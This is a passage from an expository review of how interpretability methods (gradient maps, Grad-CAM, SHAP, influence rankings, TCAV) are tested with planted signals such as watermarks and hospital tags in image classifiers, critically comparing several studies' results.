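Zhou and colleagues therefore grade heatmaps against the joint effective region. The effective region of an alteration is the set of pixels it changes, and the joint region combines these sets for all the alterations in the experiment. In their example, positive images have a watermark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could ignore the bottom edge and classify an image as negative because its top edge has no watermark. An experimenter who expected the heatmap of a negative image to highlight the bottom watermark would then reject a correct heatmap. The joint region includes both edges for images of both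 classes.

The joint region also has to cover every place where a moving signal could appear. The watermark lands at a random position inside a rectangle, so the whole rectangle counts, including the parts the watermark doesn't cover in a given image. The test becomes more lenient as the region grows, so it works best for signals that stay within a small area. If the signal covered the whole image, every heatmap would have all of its weight inside the region and get a full score.

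### The dispute over birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In its background experiment, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* trained a network on images that placed every bird against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When tested on skies and bamboo forests without any animals, the network chose the matching class 97 percent of the time. The paper took this as proof that the network had learned the association. It graded heatmaps against an ideal answer that gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal.

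Zhou and colleagues object to this ideal answer. They trained a model on the same dataset and found that it reached high accuracy on the background alone, the animal alone, and both together. Such a model may well use the animal when one is present, so a heatmap that highlights the animal could be correct and still score poorly on the test.

Their second objection concerns the outline. A background with a dog-shaped hole in it contains the shape of a dog, so a heatmap that leaves out the animal exactly and highlights everything around it could still come from a network that uses the animal's contour. They raise similar objections to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), which also combines objects with new backgrounds.

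The 97 percent result supports part of the original conclusion, because the network is unlikely to have told the two backgrounds apart in this way without learning which animal went with each. But a test on backgrounds alone does not show what the network does when the animal is also present. Testing it on dogs in front of the sky would have shown whether the animal or the background prevails. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses such conflicts in its formal definition of a shortcut, which compares two features by the model's performance on images where they point to different classes.

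The spurious score also involves conflicts of this kind, because the added tag indicates one class and the bones in the radiograph indicate another. A score above 0.85 is therefore stronger evidence of reliance than high accuracy on the signal alone. But Adebayo and colleagues grade heatmaps of their spurious models against an ideal that marks only the signal as important. A model could follow the tag in nearly every conflict and still use the bones to some extent, so part of the objection applies to their later work too.

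### What label reassignment costs

Label reassignment gives the strongest guarantee that the model relies on the watermark, but it makes the task unnatural. At *r* = 0.5 the labels are unrelated to the birds, so the watermark is the only useful feature. Real datasets with a shortcut usually contain other useful features too, so a method that finds the watermark at *r* = 0.5 could still miss it in a model that also uses beaks and feathers. Failure at *r* = 0.5 is more informative than success, because the method has missed the only feature that predicts the label.

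The switched labels also limit what else researchers can test with the same dataset. Someone looking through the images might notice that many are mislabelled and stop before finding the watermark. An audit for labelling errors would correctly flag the dataset, but because of the switched labels, not the watermark. Choosing species that look alike makes the wrong labels less obvious to people, though an expert or a good classifier could still find them.

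A value of *r* between 0.5 and 1 is a compromise. At *r* = 0.8, the birds alone allow an accuracy of at most 80 percent, so a model with 95 percent accuracy must be using the watermark to some extent. The drawback is that the model may use both the birds and the watermark, which makes the correct heatmap less definite. Zhou and colleagues address this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit for a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds, on its own and on top of the others. They derive that, for a model with perfect accuracy, the region of the signal should receive at least 1.5 − *r* of the credit, which is all of it at *r* = 0.5, at least 70 percent at *r* = 0.8, and at least half at *r* = 1.

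The last figure shows why the rule can't replace checking whether the model relies on the watermark. At *r* = 1 the labels are all true again, so a model can ignore the watermark and still be perfect. The definitions Zhou and colleagues use would still give the watermark half the credit, because its presence or absence is enough to determine the label. They note that this calculation is somewhat counter-intuitive.

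The spurious score, by contrast, works with true labels and a realistic task, but the experimenter has to train the model first and hope that it learned the signal. If too few models pass the threshold, a stronger signal or a higher dose may help, but either makes the test less realistic. It makes sense to test an audit method with both designs. Label reassignment shows whether the method works in the simplest case, and true labels with a measured score show whether it still works when other features compete with the signal.

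### When a network takes up a planted signal

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that a network's preference for a feature depends on both predictivity, meaning how well the feature predicts the label, and availability, meaning how easily the network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with two features. The "core" feature gave the right label 90 percent of the time, and the "shortcut" was never more reliable than that, but they could make it larger in the input. Networks preferred the larger feature when both were equally reliable, and with a big enough difference in size they preferred it even when it was less reliable. The bias grew with network depth, and linear models were relatively free of it.

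They also used several approximations to derive a formula for a wide network with one hidden layer. Let *a* be the size of a feature and *μ* the distance of its class averages from zero, which increases with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to *μ* ≈ 1.28 and one of 0.85 to *μ* ≈ 1.04, so the network should be more sensitive to the less reliable feature once it is about 1.24 times as large as the more reliable one. In a purely linear network, the same calculation gives no preference for the larger feature.

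The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable indicator. In photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds whose background indicated the wrong class.

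Size cannot be the whole explanation, since Wu and colleagues ruined a classifier by changing one pixel per image. Yu and colleagues propose that networks take up signals that a linear rule can separate. They studied several kinds of "unlearnable" noise, faint noise that people can add to their photographs to make them useless for training. A linear model could predict the class from the noise alone with 91.5 to 100 percent accuracy, compared with 49.9 percent for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They then made linearly separable noise from random numbers, without using a network, and it disrupted training about as well. When they added this noise to the training images of only one class, a ResNet-18 recognised 2.7 percent of that class's clean test images and 94.7 percent of the others.

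This noise consisted of 8 × 8 blocks of equal values, while the version that the network ignored, described at the start of this section, had no such blocks. A likely reason for the difference is that a crop or flip misaligns fine-grained noise, so that the same pixel no longer has the same value throughout a class, while large blocks still overlap after a small shift. A signal therefore has to remain easy to extract after augmentation, not just be simple in the stored images.

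The timing also varies, and a network may learn the planted signal before or after the real features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task in which the true label depends on whether two features agree, so neither is useful alone. Standard training can learn this rule from a certain number of examples, but that number is no longer enough when a simple linear shortcut is available. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used faint random noise that was the same for all images of a class, and their network learned to recognise real objects first. Its accuracy on clean images collapsed only after about the fifteenth epoch. The noise may have been too weak at first to compete with the objects. A network that relies on a planted signal after 60 epochs might not have done so after 10, so the check has to use the same version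 of the model as the audit.

The number of marked examples affects each kind of reliance differently. Huang and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 class its own noise pattern, designed to be easy to learn, and added it to every training image in the class. Accuracy on clean images fell to 16.4 percent. When they left a random 20 percent of the images clean, accuracy was 87.2 percent, slightly better than the 84.3 percent from training on those clean images alone. The clean images were enough to teach the network what the objects look like. Only a test on marked images could show whether it had also learned the noise.

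Yang and colleagues found that a handful of examples can produce this second effect, and that networks generally learned patterns spread over the whole image more easily than small shapes. They explain the effect with a linear model in which it depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared strength of the pattern divided by the ordinary variation in the same part of the input. When this ratio is high, the pattern's influence jumps as soon as any share of the examples carries it. Adding random noise to the images and penalising large weights both reduced the effect in real networks, but neither removed it. Larger networks did not always learn the pattern more easily.

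Predictivity and availability are also hard to vary separately in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the true label gets stronger. Weakening the correlation therefore makes the signal both less predictive and harder to learn. There is also no reliable ranking of signals by type. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks classifying tissue samples, textiles or galaxies rely mostly on a few broad, gradual variations in the image, although finer detail predicts the label better. But networks also learn signals made of a single altered pixel, which is about as far from a gradual variation as a signal can be.

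Tsoy and Konstantinov split each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on images with matching digits and others on images with random digits, to see which blocks caused the extra errors. Early layers contributed mainly by encoding the digit, and deeper layers by losing features of the real objects. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and the pattern varied considerably between datasets and network designs. A reliance check on one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both were trained on the same altered images.

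## Tests of heatmaps and training-example rankings

If a model relies on a planted signal, a heatmap of its predictions should highlight the signal. In a textbook exercise with a white marker on automobiles, the heatmaps did this well. Results were much less encouraging in three larger experiments, which used other signals and mostly other methods.

### A white marker on automobiles

The exercise compares two kinds of heatmap. A gradient map rates each pixel by how much a small change to it would affect the model's score for a class. If *f*(*x*) is that score for image *x*, pixel *i* gets the value |∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*|. These maps tend to look speckled.

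Grad-CAM uses one of the network's later layers, whose output consists of several channels. Each channel is a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes two steps:

1. For each channel *Aₖ*, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in the grid. The average of these gradients is the channel's weight, *αₖ*.
2. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels up, and set negative sums to zero. The map is max(0, Σ *αₖAₖ*), stretched to the size of the image.

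In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model, Birchfield (2026) trained a small network to distinguish cats from automobiles on 300 CIFAR-10 images of each. He trained a second network on the same images with a white 5 × 5 square in the top left corner of every automobile image. The second network's accuracy was 98.0 percent on marked test images and 63.0 percent on clean ones, compared with 83.5 percent on marked images and 86.5 percent on clean ones for the first network. If the test set was balanced and the second network recognised every clean cat, it recognised only 26 percent of the clean automobiles.

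The table shows how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the square's 25 pixels.

| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | clean | 56% | 92% |

The square covers 2.4 percent of the image, so a randomly placed peak would seldom land there. The first row is a negative control, which shows that a white square does not attract the peak by itself. A heatmap can correctly highlight the empty corner of a clean image, because a missing marker is evidence for "cat".

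Birchfield thinks Grad-CAM did better on clean images because averaging over a whole channel smooths out noise in individual pixels. That doesn't explain why the corner stood out at all. Grad-CAM weights channels, not locations, so the network's filters must have responded to the corner even without the marker. Convolutional networks usually add a border of zeros around the image, which could make a corner recognisable. A marker in the middle might be harder to locate after it is removed. The exercise reports only one small network for each condition, so the percentages might well change with another training run.

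### How much importance falls on the altered pixels

In their experiment with similar bird species, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of all importance that fell on the altered region, which takes the whole map into account, unlike the position of the peak. If *sᵢ* is the score of pixel *i*, this share is the sum of |*sᵢ*| over the region divided by the sum over the whole image. For the 70 ResNet-34 networks they graded, only the alteration predicted the labels, so nearly all the importance should have fallen inside the region, whatever its size. If the scores were scattered at random, the region's share of the importance would only be about the same as its share of the image's area.

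Besides gradient maps and Grad-CAM, they tested three methods:

- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 50 copies of the image, each with some random noise added.
- LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels and hides various combinations of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the visible patches, and uses the size of each patch's coefficient as its importance.
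- SHAP estimates Shapley values, the division of credit described in the previous section. The version they used approximates these values from gradients and takes the test images as its points of comparison.

None of the methods consistently came close to 100 percent. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of the importance in regions that covered 40 percent of the image. A pixel inside the region got roughly three times as much importance as one outside (69/40 against 31/60). A viewer might notice the region on such a map, but almost a third of the importance lay on pixels that could not have helped the network. SHAP's success also depended heavily on the type of alteration.

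The methods often located a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the networks detected the watermark as an object and defaulted to the other class if they found none. LIME has a further difficulty because it works by hiding patches, which can easily remove a watermark but can't create one. Zhou and colleagues' watermark also varied in position, whereas the automobile marker left one specific spot empty.

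They also followed each network through training. As accuracy rose, the network must have relied more on the alteration, so the share of importance inside the altered region should have grown. It grew steadily only for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy.

Another test used 100 networks trained on fainter and stronger versions of the alterations, with the affected regions unchanged. SHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones, and the other combinations showed no consistent trend. This is a problem for audits because people most need heatmaps for artefacts they would not notice themselves.

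The last experiment varied how well the original bird predicted the label. The altered region could lose importance as the bird became more predictive, according to the Shapley calculation described earlier. SHAP's scores for watermarks followed this pattern. Gradient maps stayed within the predicted range only for images with the watermark, and no method showed the pattern for the other alterations. Zhou and colleagues find it worrying that even SHAP departed from the Shapley calculation. However, their calculation concerns accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP explains individual predictions, so the two need not match exactly.

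Before any real audit, they recommend a "dry run" that involves training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the chosen method highlights it. This is a positive control. They also say that a method should give little importance to features unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images. Their image experiments did not include such a feature, so a method that highlighted every watermark would have done well in their watermark tests.

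### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues included a test for false alarms. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in one class of each of three datasets: hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They used the spurious score to select models that relied on a signal and normal models that did not.

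The tests covered gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients gradually blends a baseline image, here the darkest possible one, into the real image. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but discards negative values at each layer as it moves back through the network.

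To compare two maps they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. In the following measures, the ideal map gives importance only to the planted signal:

- Known signal: how closely the spurious model's map of a marked image resembles the ideal map. A high value is good.
- Unknown signal: how closely the spurious model's map of a clean image resembles the normal model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the user.
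- False alarm: how closely the two models' maps of a marked image resemble each other. A high value is bad, because the normal model would appear to use the signal too.

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map of a marked image with the ideal map. The table gives the results for the hospital tag, where "Gradient methods" means gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

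| Images | Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | Normal model vs ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient methods | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.46 to 0.56 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient methods | 0.47 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 0.45 to 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.48 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
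| Dogs | Gradient methods | 0.71 to 0.79 | 0.39 to 0.42 | 0.59 to 0.68 | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can confirm a visible signal that the user already suspects, but do not reveal an unknown one. The first claim fits the table, but the second is doubtful, because on their own scale a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and only values above 0.75 are high. By that scale, the gradient methods gave noticeably different maps for the two models on the hand X-rays, even on clean images, and only guided backpropagation gave maps that looked much alike.

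A difference between the maps wouldn't necessarily alert an auditor, though. Two normal networks that started from different random weights might also produce maps with a similarity of 0.37. The experiment reports no such comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the tag. Someone auditing a single model also has no normal version to compare it with.

The unknown-signal measure also combines two separate difficulties: the user does not suspect the tag, and none of the images show it. Accidental tags are usually in the test images too, so a heatmap could highlight one to a user who had never thought of it. Finding out whether people notice requires a user study, which the same researchers also ran.

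Their evidence of false alarms is stronger. The normal models' maps resembled the ideal map almost as closely as the spurious models' maps did. For gradient maps of dogs, the normal model came closer, at 0.76 against 0.71. Part of this similarity may be unrelated to the tag, since the ideal map is black everywhere else and any mostly dark map could resemble it to some extent. Even so, a user would have had trouble telling the two models apart. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial on heatmaps for medical images, mentions another possible cause of this confusion. Software often rescales each map separately, which can make a weak response look as intense as a strong one.

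The results for stripes were similar to those for the tag. For the blurred background, the known-signal measure was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all datasets and methods, so the maps failed even when the experimenters knew what to look for. This result is less certain because the paper gives conflicting values for the hand X-rays. The main figures are 0.13 to 0.21, but an appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, under a label that the paper doesn't define.

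### Conspicuous watermarks and informative ones

A normal model's heatmap might highlight a tag simply because the tag has sharp edges and bright letters. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs and a translucent watermark in three arrangements. In the linked arrangement, 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs had the watermark. In the balanced one, half of each class had it, so it was unrelated to the label. In the third, no training image had it.

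They trained 25 networks for each arrangement, one for each combination of five data splits and five sets of initial weights. The table shows the average AUC on each kind of test set.

| Training images | Linked test set | Balanced test set | Test set without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

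The networks with linked training images clearly used the watermark, since they did much worse when it no longer indicated the class. Those with balanced training images did about equally well on all three test sets.

For the heatmaps, the researchers took clean test images and made a watermarked copy of each. They divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means that the heatmap gave the area only average importance. They tested integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP, deconvolution (which is closely related to guided backpropagation), and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

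For all three kinds of training, the ratio was about 2 for images with the watermark and about 1 for images without it. Across all networks, whether the test image had the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned from linked or balanced images explained only 2 to 3 percent. The difference between linked and balanced training was in the right direction and far too consistent to be chance, but nobody could recognise it in a single heatmap. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all, also gave watermarked areas a higher ratio.

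Some of this importance is legitimate, because a watermark can cover part of an animal and a network may have to take it into account to recognise what is underneath. The highlight may also be justified for networks that had never seen a watermark in training, because adding one at test time lowered their accuracy. The balanced arrangement is the better negative control, because its networks performed almost the same with and without watermarks. Their heatmaps still looked much like those of the networks that used the watermark as a shortcut.

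Clark and colleagues then reversed the encoding of the images, so that bright pixels had low numbers and dark pixels had high ones. The networks performed about as well as before, but the SHAP version and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of training. A likely reason is that its formula multiplies by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zero, a pixel close to zero gets almost no importance whatever the network does with it. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, probably because they respond more to edges.

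A related experiment changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. When half the animals were darker and half the vehicles lighter, networks used brightness as a shortcut, and their AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 on images where brightness was unrelated to the class. But the share of importance that heatmaps gave to the lightness channel depended mainly on the brightness of the test image, regardless of what the network had learned. Deconvolution was an exception, giving lightness more importance in altered images only when brightness had been informative in training.

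The researchers conclude that these heatmaps depend far more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how informative it is. The way they summarised the maps may have contributed to this result. They ignored the sign of each pixel's importance, which shows whether the pixel supports a class or counts against it. In a network that has learned a shortcut, the watermark should consistently favour "dog", while in a balanced network it could count for or against "dog".

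The horse and zebra experiment described earlier supports this objection. Hinns and Martens also used a version of LRP, but they averaged the signed values over each region before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative values cancelled out. Their watermark stood out only at doses of about 15 percent or more, although all the networks were tested on the same watermarked images. If conspicuousness alone had determined the result, the watermark would have stood out at every dose. The two experiments differ in other ways, so a direct test would have to compare both ways of summarizing the values on the same networks.

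### Why the automobile marker was easier to find

The most informative figure in the automobile exercise is that Grad-CAM's heatmaps peaked in the empty corner on 92 percent of clean images. A heatmap that highlights a white square may be responding to its edges, but a conspicuous marker can't explain peaks in a corner that has no edges. However, the exercise lacks a matching control because it doesn't report how often heatmaps for the network trained without the marker peaked in the same corner on clean images.

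Clark and colleagues saw nothing similar on their clean images, where the watermark's usual place had about average importance even for networks that used the shortcut. They did not test Grad-CAM or plain gradient maps, so the choice of method could explain the difference. The difference could also come from how strongly the marker was linked to the class. Every training automobile had the marker and no cat did, so an empty corner was perfect evidence for "cat". In Clark and colleagues' data, 80 percent of dogs and 20 percent of cats had watermarks, so a missing watermark was much weaker evidence.

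Google PAIR's interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) shows how saliency maps change with the share of a class that is watermarked. The group trained networks on cats and dogs with a watermark on all, half or none of the cats. They then counted how many of the 0.5 percent of pixels with the strongest gradients were in the watermark's rectangle. When all the cats were watermarked, most of these pixels were inside it, although the result was less clear for clean images. When half the cats were watermarked, the maps still highlighted the watermark on most of the dogs that the network mistook for cats. But when the network mistook clean cats for dogs, few maps highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been.

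These few highlights are not necessarily failures of the method. Google PAIR notes that a network trained on both watermarked and clean cats may misclassify a clean cat because it has learned cats poorly, not because the watermark is missing. Adding the watermark to the same image would help distinguish these causes. If the network still classified the image as a dog, the missing watermark was probably not the main cause of the error.

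The results also depend on how the maps are read. The automobile exercise counts only the brightest point, while the watermark study averages over an area. An area can receive twice the average importance even when the brightest point is elsewhere, such as on the animal's face. So the 0 percent for the network trained without the marker does not prove that the marker got no extra importance.

Both the exercise and Google PAIR's article also depend on knowing the signal's location in advance. The experimenters could check whether the importance in each image lay in one particular rectangle. Someone with no suspicion sees a bright corner in one map and a bright ear in the next and has to decide which is odd, so even an accurate map may be of little use to them. One of the article's networks recognised animals by their colour, but its maps highlighted faces and bodies, which looks reasonable.

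An auditor who does not know about a planted signal may still be able to find it if its position is fixed, by recording the peak of every heatmap and plotting the positions together. For the automobile network, 92 percent of Grad-CAM's peaks on clean images would form a tight cluster in an empty corner, which would look suspicious. Birchfield did not try this. The method would not work for a watermark whose position varies, and it would need ordinary networks for comparison, since their peaks may also cluster, for example near the centre, where photographers tend to place the subject.

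Pooling the heatmaps of marked images would be riskier. Clark and colleagues extracted the strongest shared pattern from the heatmaps of all their watermarked test images. The watermark was visible in this pattern for every method and every kind of training, including training without watermarks. An auditor who relied on this pattern would have found the watermark each time but also wrongly flagged the balanced networks.

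### What rankings of training images add

A heatmap of a test image can't point to something that appears only in the training data, except by highlighting an empty place. Influence rankings look at the training data directly. For a given test image, they order the training images by how much the loss on the test image would change if each training image counted slightly more or less in training. The method became known in deep learning through Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). With *z* for a training image, *t* for the test image and *ℓ* for the loss, the influence is

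*I*(*t*, *z*) = −∇*ℓ*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*).

The two gradients show how each image would push the network's weights. *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, corrects for how easily the weights move in each direction. A negative value means that counting *z* more heavily in training would reduce the loss on *t*.

In the original work, Koh and Liang provided some evidence that the formula captures real effects by using it to design invisible changes to training images. When they attacked each of 591 test images separately, changing two of the 1,800 training images reversed the prediction for 77 percent of the test images, and changing ten reversed all but one. However, they trained only the last layer of the network, and later research found the estimates fragile for deep networks.

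Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained a simple linear model to imitate each network and computed the influences for that model instead. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original network's. The resulting rankings of training images also agreed fairly well with those from two other methods, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76. However, the rankings would miss any shortcut that the linear model did not reproduce.

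When the researchers gave the spurious model a test image containing the signal, a larger share of the top-ranked training images also contained it. This happened for the tag, the stripes and the blur, so the rankings responded to the blurred background, which heatmaps had apparently missed. But users needed a test image with the signal, and then had to notice what the top-ranked images had in common. On clean images, the rankings of normal and spurious models did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

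The rankings could make a faulty model look better. A common check, the identical class metric, measures how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. For a hand X-ray of a child before puberty, a good model should rank other hands of that age highest. For a tagged test image, a model that relies on the tag ranks tagged training images highly. These all come from the same age group, so the shortcut raises the metric. A user who checked only the labels would become more confident in the model, an effect Adebayo and colleagues call "illusory confidence". They also found it with knee X-rays.

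The same coincidence limits what a user can learn by looking at the images. At a dose of 100 percent, every hand image has the tag, so even a network that ignored the tag and ranked images by bone shape would return a page of tagged hands. Seeing the tag on all of them shows that the tag is in the data, which may be enough reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model uses the tag.

Bacha and George instead start from a misclassified image, so they don't need a marked test image. They put a red square in the lower right corner of every training image of a sheep, trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows, and chose an unmarked image of a sheep that the network misclassified as a cow. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep and not the empty corner, the opposite of its usual behaviour in the automobile exercise. They show this for only one image, and their network was pretrained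 on ImageNet, so it probably had better features for recognising animals.

Their ranking of training images, which uses the cosine between gradients, returned sheep with the red square. Since all the training sheep had one, the ranking alone could not show whether the match came from the square or the animal. The heatmap of the training image made that distinction by highlighting the square. They had also tried influence functions, but these tended to return outliers, such as mislabelled images, for many different test images. The cosine divides by the length of the gradients, which prevents unusual images with large gradients from dominating the list.

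A separate experiment tested whether these heatmaps mark the training-image pixels that affect the loss on a test image. For 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 test and training images, the researchers kept only part of the training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the altered image. Keeping the 20 percent of pixels that the heatmap scored highest lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20 percent raised it by 0.083. The advantage shrank as more of the image was kept, and at 70 percent it was no longer statistically clear.

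This test supports the method on ordinary images, but the sheep experiment has no negative control. A heatmap of a training image might highlight the red square because it is conspicuous, just as heatmaps of test images highlighted the watermark on cats and dogs. Training another network with the square on half the sheep and half the cows would show whether the heatmap still highlights the square when it is unrelated to the label.

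## Tests of concept-based audits

A concept score refers to a property named in advance, so readers don't have to work out what it represents, as they do with a highlighted patch in a heatmap. It can cover properties that have no outline, such as overall brightness, and it describes the whole model instead of one image. But a network's activations contain a lot of information that never affects its predictions, so a concept-based method can easily find a property that the model doesn't use.

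### From a linear probe to a TCAV score

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from one layer of a network, whose output for each image is a list of numbers:

1. Collect images with the property and images without it.
2. Run them through the network and record the layer's activations, *a*(*x*).
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activations. It computes *w*·*a*(*x*) + *b*, where *w* is a list of weights, and answers "present" if the result is positive.
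4. Measure its accuracy on images that played no part in the fitting.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) went a step further in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They use the probe's weights as a direction and measure whether moving in that direction changes the prediction:

1. Scale *w* to length 1. The result, *v*, is the concept activation vector (CAV), which points from images without the property towards images with it.
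2. For each image of the class under study, compute how the class score *h* responds to a small step along *v*. This sensitivity is *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*))·*v*.
3. The TCAV score is the share of these images for which *S*(*x*) is positive.
4. Repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images as the examples without the property. Keep the result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value expected for a property with no consistent effect.

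The score ignores the size of *S*(*x*), so it can be 1 even if the effect is too small to change any prediction.

A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is high when a photograph shows the dark ring of a microscope lens, the second is high when a mole is irregular, and the melanoma score depends only on the second. A probe for the ring could reach 100 percent accuracy. The CAV for the ring would be (1, 0) and the gradient of the melanoma score would be (0, 1), so the sensitivity would correctly be zero.

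If most of the images with a ring also show melanomas, both activations help to predict the ring, so the fitted vector points partly along the second activation. The sensitivity then becomes positive, even though only the audit images have changed and the model is the same. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes the same problem in a hospital whose pneumonia X-rays usually carry a marker for the left or right side. An audit based on correlations would report the marker as important to a model whose predictions stay the same with or without it.

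### Captions, tags and blur

In an early test with planted signals, Kim and colleagues wrote the class name at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. To estimate what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. For cabs, both this accuracy and the TCAV score for the image were high at every replacement rate. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

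They call this an approximate ground truth. Unlike a spurious score, it does not show whether a wrong word could override the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues applied TCAV to the bone-age models described earlier, testing both clinical concepts and the planted signals. TCAV detected reliance on the hospital tag and the stripes, but not on the blurred background, even though they tested for blur explicitly. When they compared only the clinical concepts, the scores of spurious and normal models did not differ significantly for any of the signals, so an auditor who had not thought to test for a hospital tag would have seen nothing unusual.

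TCAV produced no false alarms on normal models, so it did better here than the heatmaps in the same study. But finding no significant difference is fairly weak evidence that there is none, and later experiments with more strongly correlated audit images did produce false alarms.

*DDxBasis* (2026) partly addresses the problem of unlisted signals. It repeats the planted-signal test with a green dot on melanoma images. Moving the dot to other classes lowered the model's accuracy by 25.1 and 11.5 percentage points in two cases, but did not affect a model trained without dots. The dot's influence was spread over 12 of the model's 144 concept units. Regrouping these units put most of the dot's evidence for melanoma on one axis (83 and 74 percent), which a separate image-and-text model matched to the phrase "a green dot" ahead of clinical terms. This makes a scattered signal easier to notice. However,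 such image-and-text models usually choose from a supplied list of phrases, so someone may still have to think of including dots.

### When the probe's weights point the wrong way

A good probe can yield a bad CAV even when the property is unrelated to the class. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Navigating Neural Space* that a probe's weights are chosen to separate two groups of images, and the best way to do that may be to use activations unrelated to the property.

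Suppose a timestamp raises the first of two activations by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the true direction is (1, 0). Both activations share random noise with variance *s*², and each has independent noise with variance *σ*². The second activation carries no information about the timestamp, but subtracting it from the first cancels much of the shared noise. If the first activation has weight 1, the best weight for the second is −*s*²/(*s*² + *σ*²). When *s*² is nine times *σ*², this weight is −0.9, and the probe's direction is 42 degrees away from the true one. A network that used only the second activation would appear to respond negatively to timestamps, although they don't affect its output.

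Pahde and colleagues propose a simpler vector, the average activation of images with the property minus the average of images without it. In the example, the noise averages out and the vector points along (1, 0).

They tested both vectors, the difference of averages and the probe's weights, with planted signals. These allow an exact comparison because the true direction for any image is the difference between its activations with and without the signal. They put a timestamp on 1 percent of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20 percent of the hand X-rays in one bone-age class. They also used artificial birds whose class depended on a single body part. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction on all three datasets, while the probe's weights were better at separating the images.

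The networks learned the timestamp even at the low dose. Adding the timestamp to every test image lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 84 to 54 percent.

For the birds, the defining body part was the only valid clue, so the TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. The difference of averages gave the most extreme score possible for all three networks. Probe-based vectors gave that score only for ResNet-18 and understated how much the other two networks depended on the body part.

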